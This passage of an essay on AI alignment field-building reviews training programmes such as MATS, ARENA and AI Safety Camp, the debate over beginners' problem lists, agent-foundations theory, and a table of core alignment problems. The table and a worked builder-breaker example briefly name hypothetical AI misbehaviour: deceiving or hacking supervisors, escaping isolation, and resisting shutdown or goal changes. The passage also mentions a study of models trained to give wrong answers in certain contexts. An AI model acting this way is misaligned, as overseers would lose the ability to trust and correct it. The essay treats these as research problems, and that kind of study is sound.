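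It is less clear that the background matters as much as he thinks. MATS compared predictors, including education, with mentors' ratings, and none was strong in all three cohorts. But those mentors were mostly judging other kinds of work, so their ratings are weak evidence about who could make progress on ELK. One commenter on Wentworth's post found the claim about physicists absurd. The commenter thought that people with many kinds of technical degree could learn to push through hard problems, and that critical thinking did more than technical fluency to prevent streetlighting. Nobody has tested either view by giving the same hard problem to people with different training.

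### ARENA and AI Safety Camp

ARENA's course trains participants on well-scoped problems. They build small language models and reproduce published results, including the study of how GPT-2 Small fills in a missing name. They finish with a week on a project of their own.

Participants believe they learn a lot. In the summer of 2026, they rated their interpretability skills on average at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. Their average rating for designing tests of language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. One participant thought studying alone wouldn't have been much slower, and that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. These results support Nanda's claim that concrete exercises get people started, although they are all self-reported.

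At the end of the course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. ARENA says all six had received or accepted their offers before the course began, so the course can't have caused them. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Most of the rest were applying or planned to. The participants answered on the last day, so the report doesn't show what they chose to work on afterwards.

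AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small project teams for a few weeks, has a longer follow-up. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024). Arb looked up what 101 participants from three earlier camps went on to do, so that the results wouldn't depend on who answered a survey. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had since published something unrelated to their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

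The result of Arb's survey depends heavily on how people who didn't reply are counted. Four of the 24 people who replied, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it had been pivotal for none of the participants who didn't reply, the figure would be 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%.

Among the people who had changed direction, Arb named Fabien Roger, whom it considered typical of the eight, and Alex Mallen, whom it considered the most impactful. Roger went to Redwood Research and Mallen to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, and both then worked on ELK. Roger led the work on Redwood's sensor-tampering tasks. Mallen trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, then tried to recover the right answers from their internal activity. Both entered the field through a project lasting a few weeks and soon took up part of a problem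 that Wentworth considers hard. But Arb picked them as examples of what the camp can produce, and they worked on the part of ELK that researchers can measure.

Arb didn't judge the quality of anyone's research because it thought doing so was too difficult. It suggested investigating why other participants never moved into AI safety, for instance whether they lost interest or failed to get funding. That would directly test Wentworth's selection model.

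### People who took problems from Nanda's list

The online index to Nanda's list has a column where people can claim a problem by leaving their name and the date, so one simple way to choose cases is to take everyone who left both. In the first 116 entries, which cover three categories and part of a fourth, seven people claimed 11 problems between them. Three were rated A, the easiest rating, six were rated B and two were rated C. Nobody had claimed a problem rated D, the kind that a researcher has to scope before starting.

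One of the seven people made five of the claims, all on toy models of how networks store more features than they have neurons. This person claimed an A problem in mid-April 2023, for which the index links to a post, and had claimed a C problem in the same category by 1 May. This is a small example of what the skill reply predicts, though claiming a problem doesn't show that the person solved it. Someone else signed up in July 2023 to look for a general pattern in backup heads, a question close to the one Rushing and Nanda studied the following year.

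The index doesn't show whether these people finished, moved to theory or left alignment. Many others must have used the list without signing it, and those who signed were probably keener or more sociable than most. Seven people are also too few to settle the argument, but asking them what they did next would take little effort.

### People who left, and people who nearly did

The commenter who found the claim about physicists absurd had quit alignment, partly because of how the field funds people. They had heard that alignment was the hardest problem of the century and desperately needed talent, then found that funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. They had also burned out, which they blamed on a habit of concentrating hard on getting something done. They thought some people need "slow work", in which many small failures eventually add up to something, and that funders should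 bet on people instead of projects.

This is close to what Wentworth's selection model predicts, since the pressure to show results drove out someone who wanted to work more slowly. But it doesn't fit a pattern of theorists leaving and experimenters staying, because this person said funders wouldn't support interpretability, among other things, and interpretability is the subject of the most popular beginners' list.

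Others who struggled gave different reasons. One MATS alumnus found the programme slightly negative overall because it left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether that was useful to realise. Another had become a postdoc in a different subject and still thought about alignment in their spare time. Neither mentioned trying a problem that was too hard.

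In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun thinks that incentives for jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. He wanted to celebrate people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that hadn't worked out, because they would get little credit from the field or even from close colleagues. His complaint is about ambition rather than vagueness, but both make early results less likely.

Early judgements can also be wrong about people who later do well. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan describes applying for OpenAI internships in 2017 and 2018 and not getting an interview either time. Reviewers harshly criticized the first draft of Chan's first paper. Chan later became depressed, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the research wasn't enjoyable, and took leave from a university group to join Redwood. Chan thinks such experiences are fairly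 common among AI safety researchers, so a few bad evaluations don't mean someone can't become one.

In a separate exercise that supports this, one senior researcher compared early and later impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but many individual ratings moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A funder who had kept only those who seemed most promising early on would probably have dropped at least one of them.

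More lenient renewal would help people like these, and MATS is already more lenient than the funders in Wentworth's story. In a recruitment notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS hasn't published a breakdown of who continues, but the selection effect could still be strong if the quarter who don't continue include most of those working on vague problems.

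Many people also go from one short programme to another. For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. In two of the nine, nearly a third had done another fellowship before or after. Clay thought this was inefficient. Critics of problem lists might add that someone who moves between fellowships faces a new deadline for visible results every few months. But a second fellowship also gives people more time with a mentor and perhaps a chance to change topic, though the dataset doesn't show how many changed topic.

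### What these people would have done otherwise

MATS also reported in its recruitment notice that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This figure gives equal weight to someone doing pointless work on a popular topic and someone who has found a way to work on a bottleneck problem. Publication counts have the same weakness. Both numbers could be high even if the steering argument were entirely correct and MATS were sending people to problems that didn't matter.

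Such figures also don't show how much the programme changed. In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but this combines two very different answers. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that committed might well have entered alignment anyway. Even if an alumnus got a job because of MATS, an equally good applicant might otherwise have taken it.

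An evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it had rejected. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to make. These programmes score their applicants, and people just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good. Someone could look up where both groups were working 18 months later, much as the study of early-career scientists compared people who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, so they would have to pool their records.

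A lottery among the best applicants would give a clearer answer. One of MATS's leaders objected that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing whom they work with. He also said that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he thought was too long to wait when powerful AI may be only a few years away. His objections are weaker against comparing people whom mentors have already accepted or rejected, because that wouldn't change who gets in.

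Even a lottery would mainly show whether a programme gets people into the field. Testing the two sides' predictions about problems would require looking at the research people do. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* draws on a tracker of fellows' later papers, which lists at least one paper for about 71% of the people from four earlier cohorts. Reviewers could rate how well-scoped each paper's problem was without knowing the order of the papers, then put the ratings in order to check whether fellows moved towards vaguer questions over time. This would miss anyone who had worked on a hard problem for two years and published nothing, so MATS would need to contact those people directly.

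## Other ways to start, and what has come of them

The streetlight objection helps newcomers only if they have something better to do than work through a list. The critics have suggested several alternatives, ranging from an exercise that a beginner could try in an afternoon to proposals that would need new funders or a separate research community.

### Breaking a whole plan

Benson-Tilsen recommends a game called builder and breaker. The builder proposes a way to make AI safe, and the breaker looks for a reason it would fail. The builder then repairs the plan or thinks of another. One person can play both sides. Christiano and his co-authors looked for solutions to ELK in much the same way.

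Suppose the builder proposes an AI that draws up plans for curing diseases but can't carry them out. A second AI, trained on human judgements, checks the plans, and people carry out the ones it approves. The breaker answers that people won't fully understand the most useful plans. The checker has learned to predict what people would approve, so it will pass a harmful plan that looks fine to them. The builder makes the checker as capable as the planner, and the breaker asks why anyone should trust the checker. So the builder goes back to the weaker checker and allows only plans that people can understand step by step. The breaker replies that this AI may find few cures that people would have missed, and that a less careful company will soon offer an AI without the restriction.

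In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen tells beginners to play mainly with full proposals, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games". In these, the hard part of the problem is always assumed to be handled elsewhere, like the pea that is never under the cup the player picks. For example, if a proposal combines a planner with a checker, someone working only on the planner could assume that the checker will catch bad plans, while someone working only on the checker could assume that the planner is too weak to fool it. Both projects could go well without anyone dealing with the hard part. Problem lists mostly offer parts of plans, so a beginner could finish several entries without noticing that the hard part had been left out.

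He also wants players to draw a very general lesson from each failure and then try to refute it. One lesson from the example might be that no plan can work if the checker understands less than the planner. This lesson is too strong, because a simple program can check a formal proof that it could never have found. A better version is that the planner must supply evidence that is easier to check than to produce. The player can then look for such evidence in other people's proposals.

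Benson-Tilsen suggests finding the flaws in five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two proposals and finding the flaws in those too. He has mentored a number of people but says he doesn't know how successful this was, and he cites no results for the exercise. The research on productive failure gives some reason to expect it to help, though the students in those studies had a teacher who knew the answer. A beginner who can't find the flaw in a plan may conclude that it has none, so they need someone who can argue well against it. Still, the exercise is small enough that people could easily do it alongside a project from a list.

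### The hardest part of an easier route

People often ask Wentworth what he thinks of a project idea. His first principle for judging one is that researchers should work on the field's "Hamming problems", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. For Wentworth, these are the bottlenecks that recur when different plans fail, such as understanding agency in general and understanding what happens inside neural networks. He sees some value in trying naive ideas to find out where they fail, but thinks people who then look for clever ways around the hard parts will waste several years.

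One reader pointed out that whether to start with the hard part depends on how closely someone looks at the problem. There may be several routes to safe AI, and it makes sense to choose an easier one. Within that route, the hardest necessary part is often the best part to work on, because other people are least likely to solve it. Wentworth said this was exactly right.

On this reading, the advice is less daunting than it sounds, because a beginner doesn't have to pick the hardest problem. But they need to know a whole route well enough to tell which parts are necessary, and they won't learn that from a list of separate problems. Another reader asked what to do if the hard part turns out to be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. In computer science, people often learn from such a proof how to restate the problem so that they can solve it.

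### Paying people to attack the core problem

In the 2024 discussion about streetlighting, Benson-Tilsen called on funders to spend much more on talented newcomers who want to approach the core difficulties independently, even if this took a lot of money away from existing research. faul_sname thought funding them would be worth doing with unlimited resources, but wasn't sure about it otherwise.

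Another participant said that grantmakers had already tried this several times, meaning mainly grants for learning new skills or changing career. This person had no statistics but had met many recipients. The reply was that most such efforts fell far short of a proper attempt, so their results shouldn't count for much. A proper attempt would presumably last longer and wouldn't require conventional success. One suggestion for a PhD grant was to tell students that they could try to please academics if they wished, but that the money wasn't for that.

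A more cautious participant preferred independent researchers to have their own savings or find some way to make their work legible, and to be prepared for the most likely outcome, which is failure. Benson-Tilsen similarly tells readers to keep a way to leave and not to feel bad if they decide the work demands too much. He doesn't especially want them to do technical alignment research, because he thinks stopping the development of AGI is more important and increasing human intelligence is more worthwhile.

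At a retreat in early 2023, members of Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. They decided not to publish these ideas because they might speed up AI development, and continued studying agents made up of other agents. One member says the group had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2025, but that its funding increased in 2026 and it is now growing reasonably fast.

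### Agent foundations at MIRI

The best-known attempt to work directly on the theory was at MIRI, where a small team spent years on agent foundations. In June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting with the team (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored this research, but they had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with separate funding.

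Abram Demski, one of the researchers affected, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that by August he had been out of work for over a month and had not found a new funder. He had spent much of his research time that year on MIRI's decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs.

A MIRI employee commenting on the organisation's 2025 fundraiser called the team a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a separate, ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The second judgment is more convincing, since an organisation raising money has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

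Ngo (2026), in *What just happened*, defends the theory more strongly. He worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field, but he now works on it himself. He says it is the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, so it is the only one he would promote without looking at the specific project. One of his examples of a deep insight is a result about two programs that can read each other's code. If each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will, a theorem in logic implies that both will cooperate. Ngo concedes that nobody has yet built on such work in ways that make its depth obvious.

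The paper on cooperating programs credits its main result to a researcher who replied to Ngo, doubting that agent foundations has much to do with aligning the AI systems companies are now building. This researcher sees it only as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Researchers don't usually play down their own best results, so this is fairly strong evidence against the field's present usefulness.

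However, very few people have tried. Ngo reports that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, compared with almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Another commenter who defended the theory said that only MIRI and a handful of academics had come close to seriously looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence, while enormous effort had gone into improving neural networks.

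MIRI's decision is awkward for critics who say that streetlighting is too slow, because two of the people most worried about the hard problems came to think that the main alternative, agent foundations, is too slow as well. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect quick results from it either. He compares aligning AGI to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. In his analogy, most of today's leading alignment research is like making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, while agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around. Their work leads to calculus, which rocket builders will need, but it takes a very long time. He thinks there is a much faster approach, but neither he nor anyone he knows of has found it.

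### Physicists and mathematicians

Wentworth would rather change who enters the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he proposes recruiting people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, whatever their formal qualifications. He has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He doesn't describe how he taught them or how he judged the results.

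He wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to work on core problems. His example of the right crowd was ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment that began in 2024. The 2025 conference lasted five days and had its own proceedings, according to Longterm Wiki's *ODYSSEY*. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes the third, planned for August 2026, as an event for more than 100 people, who could propose and lead their own sessions.

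Iliad, now an organisation as well as a conference, also started running courses and fellowships in 2026. Its four-week course offers "more math and less coding" than ARENA, and Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. The first fellowship was aimed mainly at PhD students and postdocs in subjects like mathematics and physics, but open to others with similar experience. This is close to what Wentworth proposed, except that Iliad hasn't cut itself off from the mainstream. Its course includes debate, which Wentworth's Bob wastes his time on, as well as interpretability.

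These programmes grew out of a pilot with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into alignment. The call for applications, *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, describes a six-week programme in which participants write a research proposal and Iliad helps them submit it to funders. This gives participants practice at finding a question. The fellowship that replaced the pilot lasts three months, to give people time to produce substantial results. Iliad (2026) later added three more cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, because it thinks powerful AI may arrive soon and wants to bring people into the field quickly. Its fellows have even less time than those at OpenAI.

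It is too early to judge the results of this, since the last two cohorts will not finish until February and March 2027. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a donor explains why they gave the organisation $25,000. They thought some of the research it supported was unlikely to prove useful but might be critical if alignment turned out to be especially hard. They still preferred MATS's overall strategy of dividing its technical projects about equally between basic and applied research.

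### Theory without tests

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has accused theorists of protecting their ideas from refutation. He thinks they often use terms like "pre-paradigmatic" (not yet having an agreed framework) and "deconfusion" to excuse work that makes no testable predictions until AI abilities are already growing extremely fast. He described his confidence in this as medium to high.

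*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026) makes a related complaint about theories built on other theories, without clear assumptions or contact with reality. One person who sympathised had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo, ending with a section on whether any of it mattered. Researchers had developed mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 there had been real systems that could at least imitate agents. The speaker asked why so few people had checked whether a language model follows one of the proposed decision theories, or updates its beliefs as the mathematics describes, and thought either answer would be interesting.

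A defender replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before it exists, so it was better to spend decades trying to invent a torch that could shine through walls than to map everything under the street lamps. But researchers still need some way to tell whether the torch works. Another commenter thought present systems give some information about what kind of superintelligence people will build, so theorists could use them to check that they are studying the right kind of agent.

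Critics also suspect theorists of changing the problem after somebody solves it. In 2019, two researchers explained their work using the example of a household robot that had to clean without breaking vases, much like the one in the 2016 list. A LessWrong user later predicted that if such a robot were built, many people on the site would say this had never been the hard part. Another user found a comment from the time that made nearly the same point. The commenter had warned that methods for protecting vases might fail badly on very intelligent systems and so make the safety problem worse. Christiano also pointed to forecasts he had made in 2018 and admitted where he had been wrong. So at least some theorists had said in advance what they expected and what they would count as progress.

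Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, objected when Wentworth used the conference to criticise everyone else. He thinks mathematical work on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but he also finds sparse autoencoders exciting and considers research on debate vitally important. He feared that dismissing the mainstream would antagonise people and make theory harder to promote. He also thought that theory might come too late, and that more ordinary methods might succeed. He quoted another researcher, Adam Shai, who thought that people who reject the mainstream approach should do better themselves. Shai also thought that applying their ideas to a real system is one of the main ways for them to find out whether they are fooling themselves.

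Benson-Tilsen answered by asking what someone should do after explaining the major obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers and seeing every one of them fail to deal with those obstacles. A more useful reply was that mainstream research can be valuable, but the next researcher may still do more good in theory if far fewer people work on it. A newcomer could accept this without believing that most of the field is wasting its time.

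### Lists written to meet the objection

Compilers could also improve their lists, most simply by ranking the problems by importance, since readers may otherwise invent their own order. In the argument about vases, one person cited a 2019 list of 30 sources of AI risk, in which the problem was only part of one entry. The other replied that the entry came third, even though the list was unranked. But a ranking can't include problems that nobody has stated, and compilers would disagree about the order.

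A second option is to build the list from the hardest problems. Benson-Tilsen says no such list exists, but he has collected some of the core challenges in an essay, which he warns newcomers probably won't find very useful. A compiler could make hard problems more approachable by setting out one complete plan, naming every part it needs and marking the hardest. A beginner could still choose an easy part, but would know what it was for. Another list might consist of published plans for readers to find flaws in, with the known objections at the back. That would give people a definite task and some feedback while making them think about the whole problem.

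Compilers could also explain how solving each problem would help. Benson-Tilsen compares many alignment agendas to a plan for colonising a nearby star system that covers building a very fast engine and setting off, but not slowing down, steering or surviving the journey. A short explanation would make such gaps easier to spot, but people can write a hopeful sentence about almost anything, so it should also name what else has to go right and what would make the result useless. For backup heads, a compiler could write that the answer matters mainly if people plan to make models safe by deleting dangerous parts.

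One way to choose entries is to look for important problems that few people work on. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) starts from a 2023 list of core problems by a researcher known as davidad, and counts the research agendas that could address each one:

| Problem, in plain words | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool the people supervising it | 26 |
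| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Most goals give an AI reasons to seek power and preserve itself | 8 |
| An AI kept in isolation might escape | 8 |
| An AI has reasons to resist shutdown or changes to its goals | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence | 3 |
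| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may release an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
| Plans for preventing one may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 entries in the right-hand column, or 62%. Four times as many agendas could address specifying human values as could address corrigibility, the problem of an AI's reasons to resist shutdown. Someone who thinks the two problems are equally important has a reason to look more closely at corrigibility.

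But these figures don't measure the quality of the work or how many people do it, since an agenda can be one person's project or a large team's. Benson-Tilsen would probably say that many of the 24 agendas on human values avoid the hard part, in which case that problem could be neglected too. The review's compilers had only about two hours for each entry, which isn't long enough to settle that kind of dispute.

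The zero is especially hard to interpret. In the builder's plan for curing diseases, the breaker's first objection was that people might not understand the best plans. Research on debate is meant to help with this, but the compilers could reasonably have counted it under supervisors being fooled, which has 26 agendas. The problem also matters most to people who think that someone will have to take drastic action to prevent a catastrophe, and those who don't may see no need to work on it. The figure for someone else releasing an unsafe system is low partly because the review focuses on technical research, while much of the work on that problem is in policy.
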